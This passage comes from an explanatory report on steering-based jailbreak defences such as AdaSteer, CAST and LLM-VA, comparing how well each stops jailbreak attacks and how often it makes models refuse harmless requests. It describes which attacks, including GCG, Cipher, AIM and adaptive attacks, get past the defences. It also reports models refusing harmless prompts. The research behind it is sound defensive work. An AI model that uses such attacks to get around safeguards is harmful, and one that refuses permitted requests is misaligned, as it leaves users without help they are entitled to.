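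The harmfulness position is −17.0 for GCG and +18.4 for XSTest. The compliance strength is close to zero for GCG, so the push toward refusal stays in place. For XSTest, the compliance strength is 0.32, which counteracts that push.

The negative strength listed for AIM was almost certainly meant to be +0.21. The published settings limit Llama's rejection strength to between 0.08 and 0.22, and cipher jailbreaks, which have almost the same average rejection position as AIM, have a strength of 0.20. A negative strength would also have pushed AIM prompts away from refusal, but AdaSteer raised the share refused from 57% to 100%.

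With the same settings, the rejection strength adapts much less than it would under the formula alone, because it has upper and lower limits. For Llama, the line s_R = −0.02·p_R − 1.2 reaches the upper limit at a position of −71 and the lower limit at −64, and every prompt outside that narrow range gets one of two fixed strengths. At the average GCG position, the line alone would give −0.67, a large push away from refusal, so AdaSteer needs the lower limit to push those jailbreaks toward refusal. But the lower limit also means that every harmless prompt gets a push toward refusal of at least 0.08.

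The harmfulness reading alone separates the jailbreak averages from the harmless ones, with all seven jailbreak sets below −12 and all three harmless sets above 5. On Llama, then, the rejection reading mainly determines how hard AdaSteer pushes a jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version with a fixed rejection strength and only the harmfulness reading left to vary. That comparison would have been useful.

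The published settings aren't entirely reliable. They cap Llama's compliance strength at 0.25, yet its reported average is 0.30 on OKTest and 0.32 on XSTest. The upper and lower limits for Qwen's rejection strength are also swapped. Rebuilding AdaSteer from these settings would not reproduce the method exactly.

### Results on three models

Each cell gives the figure without AdaSteer, then the figure with it. The compliance rate is the average of the rates on XSTest's safe prompts and OKTest. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers with those of the unsteered model, so 50% means no change in quality.

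| Model | Defence success | Compliance on harmless prompts | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% → 91.9% | 94.4% → 97.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3% → 85.9% | 86.3% → 92.8% | 50.0% → 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% → 91.7% | 95.0% → 91.1% | 50.0% → 48.4% |

On Llama and Gemma, AdaSteer reduced both compliance with jailbreaks and refusal of benign requests. Benign refusals fell from 5.6% to 2.2% on Llama and from 13.8% to 7.2% on Gemma, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. SCANS had also reduced both kinds of error on two models, but only for plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

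Defence success improved in 20 of the 21 pairings of a model with an attack. For example, it rose from 3% to 96% for ReNeLLM on Qwen and from 1% to 86% for Multilingual on Gemma. The exception was GCG on Gemma, where it fell from 90% to 86%. Gemma's GCG jailbreaks also don't follow the Rejection Law. They lie further from refusal than those of any other attack, yet AdaSteer gave them the weakest average rejection strength, 0.004.

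To calculate the defence success rates, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each reply explicitly rejected the question, an unusual criterion that counts a harmless but confused reply as a successful attack. This matters most for Cipher, on which all three unsteered models scored zero, because the models may have misread some of the coded requests and given useless replies. AdaSteer raised the Cipher scores to between 75% and 88%, so the models refused many more coded requests, but the scores don't measure how much harm that prevented.

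Llama's published starting average of 38.1% is also doubtful, because its seven unsteered scores average 44.6%. The average would be 38.1% if the Multilingual score were 22% instead of the published 67%, and 22% is what Llama scored with the rejection vector removed. The improvement is large with either average.

AdaSteer had the highest average defence success on every model among the seven defences compared. ROSE, which changes how the model chooses each word, came second on Llama with 79.9%, but its answers won only 2.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons. Surgical came second on Gemma with 79.0% and a win rate of 39.0%, and Jailbreak Antidote came second on Qwen with 69.6% and a win rate of 42.9%. CAST did much worse on these attacks, with 63.4% on Llama, 42.0% on Qwen and 34.1% on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues also varied the settings of Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote on Llama, and found that strengthening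 defence with either method reduced compliance and answer quality. They did not include SCANS in the comparison.

The tests on harmless prompts were fairly easy. Llama already answered 94.4% of them, and Zhao and colleagues published no results for the hard OR-Bench subset because they had used it for tuning. Later tests on other harmless prompts were less favourable. In one that covered six low-resource languages, Aziz and colleagues found an average refusal rate of 31.5%.

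### Removing or replacing a vector

Zhao and colleagues tested three reduced versions of AdaSteer. One had no compliance vector, one had no rejection vector, and one replaced the compliance vector with the negative of the rejection vector.

| Model | Version | Defence success | Compliance on harmless prompts | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full AdaSteer | 91.9% | 97.9% | 50.0% |
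| Llama-3.1-8B | No compliance vector | 91.6% | 74.4% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No rejection vector | 39.6% | 98.6% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reversed rejection vector | 92.1% | 95.2% | 47.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full AdaSteer | 85.9% | 92.8% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | No compliance vector | 92.1% | 90.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | No rejection vector | 56.6% | 88.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reversed rejection vector | 91.4% | 96.6% | 46.0% |
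| Qwen2.5-7B | Full AdaSteer | 91.7% | 91.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No compliance vector | 92.9% | 79.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No rejection vector | 46.0% | 96.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reversed rejection vector | 87.4% | 90.6% | 48.1% |

Without the compliance vector, Llama's compliance rate was 74.4%, compared with 94.4% with no steering. The lower limit on the rejection strength caused this drop. Even the minimum push of 0.08, compared with a maximum of 0.22, was enough to make Llama refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts, wholly or in part.

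Without the compliance vector, Gemma lost only 2.6 points of compliance and still answered more harmless prompts than the unsteered model. Its settings allow a negative rejection strength, and the average strength is negative on all three harmless sets, so the first reading alone already pushes the average harmless prompt away from refusal. Its ordinary answers still got worse, with a win rate of only 33.1%.

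The reversed vector is a good test of the geometry because, if C is a multiple of R, replacing C with −R should preserve most of what AdaSteer does, and it did. On Llama, the reversed vector gave almost the same defence success and 2.7 points less compliance. On Qwen, both scores were lower. On Gemma, it scored higher than the full method, by 5.5 points on jailbreaks and 3.8 on harmless prompts. It lowered the win rate on all three models, by 0.3 to 3.0 points.

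Zhao and colleagues conclude that reversing the rejection vector is suboptimal and that steering along both directions is necessary. The win rates partly support the first claim. The second doesn't follow, because if their equation is correct, neither version steers along a separate harmfulness direction. The experiment compares two ways of spreading a push along R across the layers. Some of the differences may come from the size of the compliance push, since they don't report whether they refitted the strengths for −R.

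If AdaSteer kept Llama's strengths unchanged in the reversed version, the net push is s_R − s_H. With the sign for AIM corrected, the net push averages between +0.07 and +0.24 for the seven jailbreak sets and between −0.13 and −0.24 for the three harmless ones, so the method steers in both directions with a variable strength.

The version without a rejection vector provides further evidence that C acts on refusal. AdaSteer can give C a negative strength, and if a positive strength pushes away from refusal, a negative one should push toward it. These are Qwen's results:

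| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Average compliance strength | Defence success, no steering | Defence success, compliance vector only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM | 0.31 | 92% | 25% |
| Multilingual | 0.09 | 14% | 14% |
| Jailbroken | −0.13 | 46% | 46% |
| GCG | −0.18 | 88% | 90% |
| AutoDAN | −0.22 | 47% | 73% |
| ReNeLLM | −0.48 | 3% | 51% |
| Cipher | −0.52 | 0% | 23% |

Defence success collapsed on the attack with the largest positive strength and rose most on the three attacks with the most negative strengths. On Gemma, the average compliance strength was negative and defence success rose for all seven attacks. The compliance vector therefore seems to work in both directions. These results are consistent with the equation but don't prove it, because a separate harmfulness direction that also influenced refusal could produce the same pattern.

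The AIM result also shows that a wrong reading can weaken a model's refusals. Qwen refused 92 of the 100 AIM prompts without steering. The harmfulness reading placed AIM among the harmless prompts, and the resulting push toward compliance made most of those attacks succeed. In the full method, the rejection vector offset the error and Qwen refused all 100.

### Why Qwen2.5 refused more harmless prompts

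AdaSteer raised Llama's compliance rate and lowered Qwen's, although the two models started at nearly the same rate, 94.4% and 95.0%. The difference probably comes from the second reading, which barely separates harmful from harmless prompts on Qwen. A low starting level of over-refusal partly explained the SCANS results, but it can't explain this difference because both models started with it.

| Model | Harmfulness positions of the seven jailbreak sets | Harmfulness positions of the three harmless sets |
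| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.6 to −12.8 | 6.0 to 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 to 46.7 | 64.9 to 78.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 to 54.9 | 36.8 to 42.6 |

On Llama and Gemma, there is a clear gap between jailbreaks and harmless prompts along the harmfulness direction. On Qwen, the ranges overlap, and the order is the opposite of what the Harmfulness Law predicts, with most jailbreaks further toward the supposedly harmless end than the harmless prompts are. The fitted line therefore has a slope of −0.06 on Qwen, against +0.017 on Llama and +0.01 on Gemma, so Qwen gets more compliance steering for prompts that score as less safe on the harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen does not clearly distinguish the inputs along this direction, and attribute the good results to tuning on the validation set. On Qwen, then, H is an arbitrary feature that happened to be useful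 after tuning, and it is hard to call it a reading of harmfulness.

The rejection reading doesn't make up for this. Its averages on Qwen run from 113.8 to 132.9, with harmless and jailbreak datasets interspersed across that range. The average OKTest question has a rejection position of 122.0 and a harmfulness position of 42.6. The average Multilingual jailbreak is at 122.3 and 43.5. AdaSteer steers them almost the same way, with a rejection strength of 0.16 and a compliance strength of 0.12 for OKTest, and 0.17 and 0.09 for the jailbreaks.

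Even so, Qwen refused 90% of the Multilingual jailbreaks and answered most of OKTest. Individual prompts may be easier to separate than the averages suggest. Similar pushes may also have had different effects because the model's later layers still distinguished the prompts. AdaSteer's pushes are moderate enough that the model's own processing still affects whether it refuses, whereas under a much stronger push the classifier's output alone would determine the result.

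The extra refusals seem to have come mainly from OKTest. Zhao and colleagues label the two harmless test sets inconsistently, and their tables swap the results for Qwen and Gemma, so the averages are safer to use. But we can match each percentage to its test set because XSTest's safe set has 250 prompts and OKTest has 300. With AdaSteer, Qwen's compliance rates were 95.2% and 87.0%. A rate of 95.2% is 238 out of 250, and 87.0% is 261 out of 300. Neither rate is possible with the other set's size. Compliance therefore fell from 94.0% to 87.0% on OKTest and only from 96.0% to 95.2% on XSTest. This fits the compliance strengths, which average 0.12 for OKTest and 0.30 for XSTest.

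The problem was smaller on the other two sizes of Qwen2.5. On the 3-billion-parameter version, AdaSteer raised defence success from 23.9% to 80.3% and lowered average compliance by 0.7 points. On the 14-billion version, it raised defence success from 59.6% to 93.7% and lowered compliance by about 0.4 points, compared with 3.9 points on the 7-billion version. Zhao and colleagues published no positions for the 3-billion and 14-billion versions, so it is unclear whether the harmfulness reading worked better on them or the tuning happened to suit them better.

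## AdaSteer tested on prompts close to real failures

On XSTest and OKTest, AdaSteer made Llama-3.1-8B refuse fewer harmless prompts. In October 2026, Canesse and colleagues at École Polytechnique in France ran a harder test. For each model, they collected harmful requests it had answered and fitted AdaSteer and three other steering methods to it. They then tested the models on small variations of those requests and on harmless questions that resembled them. With AdaSteer, the models refused most of the harmful variations, but Llama-3.1-8B also refused 35% of the harmless questions, up from 3%.

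### How 27,870 prompts became 400 failures

PatchBench contains only confirmed failures, because a harmful prompt that a model already refuses can't test a repair. Canesse and colleagues started with RedBench, a collection of 27,870 prompts from 37 public test sets. They manually removed duplicates, malformed items and prompts whose harmful purpose was weak or vague. They gave the remaining 15,314 prompts to eight open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral. The WildGuard classifier marked 6,380 of the 122,512 replies (about 5%) as unsafe answers to the request.

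A judge model then compared pairs of these failures from the same model and picked the more harmful one. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, turned the comparisons into a ranking for each model. Canesse and colleagues read the top 200 failures for each model and kept the 50 clearest and most serious, 400 in total. Because some prompts worked on more than one model, the 400 failures come from 309 different prompts. Weapons account for 38.5% of the failures, cyber attacks for 36%, and other crime, fraud and abuse for the rest.

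Canesse and colleagues call these jailbreak failures, though some of the prompts are not disguised. Both examples they print are plain questions, one about chemical weapons and one about silencing a pistol. PatchBench therefore tests whether a model refuses undisguised harmful requests at least as much as whether it resists tricks.

### The 29 neighbours

For each failure, another model, Mistral Large, wrote 29 similar prompts, or neighbours. This invented example is much milder than the real ones:

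| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source prompt | 1 | "How can I break into my neighbour's shed without leaving any marks? Give three ways." |
| Harmful variants | 19 | "Tell me three ways to brake into my neighbour's shed that leave no marks." |
| Harmless, same structure | 5 | "How can I repaint my neighbour's shed without leaving any brush marks? Give three ways." |
| Harmless, same words | 5 | "What should I do first if someone breaks into my shed?" |

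The harmful variants are ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, three versions with changed punctuation, one with upper and lower case swapped, and three with bad spelling or grammar. A steering method may block the painting question if it has learned the form of the source prompt, or the burglary victim's question if it has learned the source prompt's alarming words.

Canesse and colleagues compute two scores for each steered model:

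correction score = share of the source prompts and harmful variants that the model refuses

preservation score = share of the harmless neighbours that the model does not refuse

With 50 failures per model, the correction score covers 1,000 prompts and the preservation score about 500. WildGuard classifies each reply as a refusal or not. On a sample of 202 replies, its labels matched the majority of three human labellers 92.6% of the time, but it missed 11 of the 78 refusals and wrongly labelled four other replies as refusals. True over-refusal is therefore probably a little higher than the preservation scores imply. The preservation score also doesn't measure quality, so a useless or garbled answer to a harmless question counts as a success.

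### Results

Canesse and colleagues tested one model from each of the four companies and later added Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. They compared AdaSteer with AlphaSteer, CAST and unconditional steering, which pushes every prompt toward refusal with the same strength. These are the correction scores, in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-4-Scout |
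| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 40.1 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 73.6 |
| AlphaSteer | 92.5 | 73.2 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 79.7 |
| CAST | 82.5 | 67.5 | 81.5 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Unconditional | 95.6 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 62.5 |

And these are the preservation scores:

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-4-Scout |
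| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 98.6 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| AdaSteer | 84.4 | 96.0 | 65.3 | 86.7 | 84.2 |
| AlphaSteer | 94.2 | 95.8 | 73.8 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| CAST | 82.4 | 91.4 | 70.8 | 76.8 | 94.6 |
| Unconditional | 66.8 | 63.2 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 94.5 |

Even without steering, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts, although they had answered the originals. Rewording a prompt or adding a typing error is often enough to make a model refuse it.

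Adapting the steering to each prompt helps. On Gemma-3-4B, AdaSteer and unconditional steering stopped almost the same share of harmful prompts, but the model refused 13% of the harmless neighbours with AdaSteer and 72% with unconditional steering. AdaSteer also beat CAST on both scores on Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. It did worse than AlphaSteer on both scores on Qwen and slightly better on both on Mistral. On Gemma, it stopped 22 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than AlphaSteer but did eight points worse on the harmless ones.

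The order changes on Llama-4-Scout, where unconditional steering preserved nearly all the harmless neighbours and AlphaSteer preserved the fewest. The strength chosen for unconditional steering was probably low on that model, since the method also stopped fewer harmful prompts there than on any other model.

Differences of a few points on a single model mean little. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write the neighbours instead, CAST's preservation score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.8 to 60.6 and AdaSteer's rose from 65.3 to 70.4, though the ranking of the methods by average score stayed the same.

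### Shared words and shared structure

The kind of harmless prompt that gets blocked depends on both the method and the model. With AlphaSteer, Llama-3.1-8B refused few of the prompts that shared words with the source but many of those that shared its structure. The two groups are the same size, and the model refused 26% of the prompts across both, so it may have refused close to half of those that shared the source's structure.

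AdaSteer caused substantial losses on the shared-word prompts with Llama-3.1-8B and milder losses with Mistral and Gemma. CAST's losses came more from the shared-structure prompts with Llama and more from the shared-word prompts with Gemma. Unconditional steering did badly on both groups of prompts, especially with Llama and Gemma.

### How Canesse and colleagues tuned the methods

They fitted each method on training prompts and chose its settings on a separate validation set containing source failures, harmful variants and both kinds of harmless neighbour. They measured the share of correct decisions in each of these four groups and picked the settings with the best average. Many harmless neighbours were still refused in the final test, even though the settings had been chosen using the same kind of prompt.

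A method can also do well on that average while refusing many harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer gained 57 points on harmful prompts and lost 32 on harmless ones, which is a large improvement if both are weighted equally. A company whose users nearly all ask harmless questions would want a different balance, and could probably raise the preservation score by accepting a lower correction score.

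The version of AdaSteer in this test also differs from the original. Zhao and colleagues computed the rejection direction from very few harmful prompts that the model had answered, whereas Canesse and colleagues had 300, along with 1,200 that it had refused. This should have made the direction more reliable. But Canesse and colleagues took their harmless examples from Alpaca and COCONOT (a dataset about when models should decline requests) rather than OR-Bench. With fewer harmless examples that look toxic, the harmfulness reading could become more sensitive to alarming words, which would fit the losses on Llama.

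They also applied the rejection push only from the middle layers onward and the compliance push only in the last quarter of the layers, instead of applying both at every layer. The published slope of the rejection line is positive on Mistral-7B, so prompts closer to refusal get a stronger push, contrary to the Rejection Law.

### Why XSTest averages can miss this

AdaSteer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on the older test sets, XSTest and OKTest, but raised it from 2.9% to 34.7% on the harmless neighbours. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate from about 5% to 6% on the older test sets and from 1.4% to 15.6% on the neighbours.

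Some of this gap may come from the refitting, because Canesse and colleagues did not run XSTest on their version of AdaSteer. But there is also good reason to expect worse results near a failure. To block a harmful request that the model used to answer, a steering method has to make the model refuse in a region where it used to comply. Harmless prompts in that region are the most likely to be wrongly refused, and the region differs from model to model. XSTest uses the same safe prompts for every model, so many of them may be far from the failures the method has to fix.

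XSTest's prompts also mostly contain alarming words and familiar themes, whereas AlphaSteer's main problem on Llama-3.1-8B was shared structure. This may be why over-refusal on XSTest barely rose in Sheng and colleagues' tests.

### Why MMLU can stay level

Canesse and colleagues also tested the four main models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the change from steering in brackets.

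| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 66.5 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 58.4 |
| AdaSteer | 64.0 (−2.5) | 50.2 (−11.9) | 62.5 (−5.8) | 54.4 (−4.0) |
| AlphaSteer | 61.6 (−4.9) | 51.7 (−10.3) | 65.8 (−2.5) | 48.2 (−10.2) |
| CAST | 63.1 (−3.4) | 60.8 (−1.2) | 68.2 (−0.1) | 57.9 (−0.5) |
| Unconditional | 45.7 (−20.8) | 40.4 (−21.6) | 62.1 (−6.2) | 41.2 (−17.2) |

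With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B lost less than a tenth of a point on MMLU but 26 points of preservation. CAST used the same refusal vector and strength here as unconditional steering, so the one-way formula again gives a rough estimate of the share of prompts that its gate flagged:

| Model | MMLU questions flagged | Harmless neighbours flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17% | 51% | 76% |
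| Mistral-7B | 5% | 22% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 53% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3% | 31% | 58% |

CAST starts steering only after the layer where it checks the prompt, so its steering may be slightly weaker than the formula assumes, but the differences are still large. On Llama, the gate seems to have flagged about half of the harmless prompts close to the failures and almost none of the MMLU questions. The MMLU score stayed level because the questions look nothing like the failures.

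The exam's format may hide refusals too. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, with and without the answer options. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even of questions they often refused in open form.

On Llama, the hidden states for frequently refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction when the questions were open-ended, but only about 0.035 when they were multiple-choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten attention heads that promote the answer letters, the probability of a refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Choosing a letter seems to compete with refusing, at least on Llama; the evidence from Qwen was weaker. A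 model steered toward refusal could keep picking letters in an exam while refusing open-ended questions.

Other steering methods can also cause failures that standard tests miss. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned steering method called ReFT-r1 on Qwen2-1.5B. The model's MMLU score went from 55.7% to 55.6%, while its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 27.6% to 76.9%. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) tested steering in the opposite direction, toward fewer refusals. Its methods reduced over-refusal and largely preserved both general abilities and refusals of plain harmful requests, but made the models much easier to jailbreak.

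MMLU can also reveal damage that the preservation score misses. On Mistral-7B, AdaSteer had both its best preservation score, 96%, and its worst MMLU loss, nearly 12 points. The model kept answering harmless questions, but its answers may well have become worse.

### Refusals the model already made

Canesse and colleagues do not subtract the refusals a model made before steering. They list the unsteered model's preservation score separately, so readers can compare it with a method's score to see how many refusals the method added on balance.

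The comparison provides almost no evidence about whether a method can remove over-refusal. The unsteered models refused only 0.8% to 2.9% of the harmless neighbours, so even a perfect method could lower the refusal rate by at most 2.9 points. Many of these refusals could also be WildGuard's errors, since it wrongly reported a refusal in about 3% of the replies that humans had labelled as non-refusals.

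The starting rate of over-refusal is low because each neighbourhood surrounds a harmful request that the model answered, and a model that answers a harmful request will usually answer a harmless version of it. AdaSteer's push toward compliance could therefore do little here except undo refusals that its own push toward refusal had caused. Testing whether it removes existing over-refusal would require neighbourhoods built around harmless prompts that the model refuses.

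### Known failures and attackers who adapt

A high correction score means a method stops small variations on known failures. The variants contain paraphrases and spelling mistakes, but nobody wrote them to defeat the steering method. Canesse and colleagues say PatchBench does not cover every jailbreak strategy and cannot certify broad robustness.

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed much more often than fixed ones. Tran and colleagues' steering method, BarrierSteer, cut the average success rate of nine fixed attacks on Gemma-2-9B from 19.5% to zero, but an attack optimised against the defended model still succeeded 53% of the time on average, though the result varied widely between runs. On Llama-2-7B, the same kind of attack succeeded only 1.6% of the time against BarrierSteer, so steering does not always fail in this way. Tran and colleagues did not test AdaSteer, and PatchBench has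 no adaptive attack, so neither shows how well AdaSteer would resist one.

These methods can protect a model that a company hosts for its users, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the steering.

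## LLM-VA and the evidence on whether harmfulness and refusal are separate

SCANS, CAST and AdaSteer all need extra code that changes hidden states while the model runs. LLM-VA, which Zhang and colleagues released in January 2026, needs no such code because it changes the model's weights once. Someone who downloads the modified weights can't remove the defence just by leaving out the steering code.

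LLM-VA is based on the claim that a model represents whether a prompt is safe separately from whether it will answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the directions for the two are nearly at right angles, and they attribute both jailbreaks and over-refusal to this separation. Other researchers have also found a separation, but its size depends on the layer, the token and how they compute the directions.

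### Two classifiers at each layer

Zhang and colleagues label each example prompt as benign or toxic and as answered or refused. For each pair of labels, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups. The unit vector perpendicular to each boundary gives a direction. The benign vector v_b points toward benign prompts, and the answer vector v_a points toward answered ones. Both boundaries pass through the origin, so the sign of a projection onto either vector gives the predicted class.

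An SVM can give a very different direction from the difference in means because only the prompts near the boundary determine the SVM's direction, while every prompt counts equally toward a mean.

The classifiers read the output of each attention or feed-forward block, not the running total in the residual stream, because a change to a block's weights directly affects only that block's output. Zhang and colleagues choose blocks whose vectors classify validation prompts accurately and point the same way as the vectors at the end of the model. They modify between 30 and 60 blocks per model (42 of 64 in Llama-3.1-8B).

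### The weight change

Let x be the row of numbers entering a block's last weight matrix W, so that the block's output is o = xW. Zhang and colleagues look for a change Δ that makes the new output's projection on v_a follow its old projection on v_b, whatever the input:

x(W + Δ)v_a = ρ·xWv_b for every x

The number ρ is the standard deviation of the answer projections divided by that of the benign projections, which puts the two on the same scale. Since the equation must hold for every x, we can drop x and rearrange:

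Δv_a = u, where u = ρ·Wv_b − Wv_a

Many matrices satisfy this. The equation fixes how far each row of Δ extends along v_a, but says nothing about the part of the row at right angles to v_a. Any such part makes Δ larger without helping, so the smallest solution has none:

Δ = u·v_aᵀ

To check it, multiply by v_a. Because v_a has length 1, v_aᵀv_a is 1 and the result is u, as required.

Putting Δ back into the block shows what the new weights do:

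new output = o + s·v_a, where s = ρ·(o·v_b) − (o·v_a)

The second term of s removes the output's existing answer score, and the first term replaces it with a multiple of the benign score. LLM-VA therefore builds two-way steering into the weights, with variable strength and no threshold.

In two dimensions, suppose that v_a = (1, 0), v_b = (0, 1), ρ = 1 and W leaves its input unchanged. Then u = (−1, 1), and Δ has the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding Δ to W gives a matrix with the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which turns any input (p, q) into (q, q). If this block alone decided whether the model answers, a positive first coordinate would mean an answer:

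| Prompt | Old output | New output | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | (−2, −3) | (−3, −3) | Still refuses |
| Jailbreak | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) | Now refuses |
| "Kill the lights" | (−1, 2) | (2, 2) | Now answers |
| Plain harmless request | (3, 2) | (2, 2) | Still answers |
| Harmful request that looks safe | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | Now answers |

A larger change, with the rows (−1, 4) and (1, 0), would give the same first coordinate but turn the second into 4p + q, which distorts the benign score. The smallest change moves the output only along v_a. It leaves the benign score unchanged because v_a is at right angles to v_b, the same property that Zhang and colleagues regard as the cause of the problem.

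In the last row, the model stops refusing a harmful request because the weight change discards the answer score, which was right, in favor of the benign score, which is wrong. The effect is weaker in a real model because the unmodified blocks still contribute to the decision.

Changing one block alters the inputs to later blocks, which can shift the later blocks' vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore recompute all the vectors and repeat the process up to 30 times, then keep the version that did best on validation prompts.

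### Results on 12 models

The 12 models had between 3 and 15 billion parameters and came from five families. The harmful test prompts came from two parts of the S-Eval collection. The harmless ones came from ORFuzzSet, a set of prompts that tend to cause over-refusal, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

On average, LLM-VA lowered the attack success rate by 18.5 percentage points and over-refusal by 22 points. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.77. AlphaSteer, the next-best method, scored about 0.69.

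The fall in both error rates is better evidence for LLM-VA than its F1 score, because F1 counts an answered harmless prompt as a success and gives no direct credit for refusing a harmful one. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would score 0.67, which is above the average for unsteered models and just below AlphaSteer's score.

LLM-VA mainly reduced whichever error a model made more often. Before the update, Mistral-7B answered 81% of the harmful prompts and refused 29% of the harmless ones, so most of the improvement was in harmful answers. The main improvement for Llama-3.1-8B was in over-refusal, because it had answered only 7% of the harmful prompts but refused 53% of the harmless ones. This follows from the update formula, in which s is large only where the answer score and the benign score disagree.

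On average, the models kept 95.9% of their original scores on six other tests. Five of these are classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and most models kept more than 97% of their scores on them. On the sixth, the mathematics problems in GSM8K, they kept 91.6%. None of the six tests measures the quality of longer answers.

Zhang and colleagues chose 500 prompts from each dataset on which the original models had made mistakes, then used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They can't have made a separate selection for each model, because Llama-3.1-8B already refused 93% of the harmful test prompts. But the selection still favours cases that need correcting, so the gains would be smaller on ordinary prompts. The training and test prompts also come from the same four datasets, which is an easier test of the benign vector than prompts from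 new datasets would be.

### SCANS and the models where LLM-VA did not win

In the same experiments, SCANS did well on some models and badly on others. It also caused by far the largest loss on the six general tests, an average of 41%. Cao and colleagues had found much smaller losses on MMLU. The borrowed settings in this retest may explain much of the 41% loss.

Zhang and colleagues describe LLM-VA as the first vector steering method to address both jailbreaks and over-refusal, but their own comparison lists SCANS and CAST as addressing both too. They did not test AdaSteer, which also uses two hidden-state measurements to decide how to steer the model.

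LLM-VA had the best F1 score on eight of the 12 models, all except Mistral-7B, Phi-3.5 4B, Phi-4 4B and Qwen3 14B. Zhang and colleagues think that Qwen3 14B needed more than 30 rounds of changes, since its score was still rising when they extended the run to 60. They say the other three had too many rounds. Phi-4 4B, for example, peaked at round 19 and then got worse.

Too many rounds is a puzzling explanation, because the method is supposed to stop when the validation score stops improving and keep the best version. But the validation set has only 50 prompts from each dataset, so the method may have kept the wrong version.

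### Uneven transfer to XSTest and OR-Bench

Zhang and colleagues also tested the modified models on datasets they had not used for training. The table gives the rates before and after LLM-VA for seven of the models and the average for all 12. The OR-Bench column covers the hard subset, and the last column gives the share of AdvBench's plain harmful instructions that the model answered.

| Model | Safe XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused | AdvBench answered |
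| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.6% → 6.6% | 48.2% → 46.9% | 0.6% → 7.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 28.7% → 29.8% | 80.5% → 82.4% | 0.6% → 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.9% → 10.5% | 7.3% → 37.3% | 54.4% → 27.3% |
| Phi-4 4B | 17.7% → 11.6% | 58.8% → 18.7% | 0.6% → 0.6% |
| Phi-4 15B | 17.1% → 11.6% | 72.7% → 53.4% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.3% → 6.1% | 21.2% → 17.7% | 0.0% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.2% → 11.1% | 40.3% → 51.9% | 0.2% → 4.8% |
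| Average of all 12 | 13.1% → 12.1% | 45.3% → 41.9% | 5.1% → 4.9% |

The reduction in over-refusal shrinks from 22 points to one point on XSTest and about three on OR-Bench. Over-refusal on XSTest fell on seven models and rose on five, and some of these changes were only one or two prompts. SCANS did worse, raising over-refusal on nine of the same 12 models.

Phi-4 4B had the best result, although it is one of the models where another method beat LLM-VA in the main test. Qwen3 14B got worse on both kinds of error. On Mistral, LLM-VA halved the number of harmful instructions answered but made over-refusal on OR-Bench five times as common, which is the trade-off it was meant to avoid.

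Compliance with AdvBench's harmful requests rose on nine models. The overall average does not show this because Mistral improved so much. Without Mistral, the average share of requests answered rose from 0.6% to 2.8%. These are the errors in the last row of the toy example, where the model used to refuse a harmful request but now answers it because the request is mistakenly scored as benign.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer partly to disagreement over what counts as harmful. They cite a finding that nearly half of OR-Bench could count as harmful under other criteria. This disagreement could explain poor results on OR-Bench, but not on AdvBench, whose instructions are plainly harmful.

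### Why a right angle does not rule out a connection

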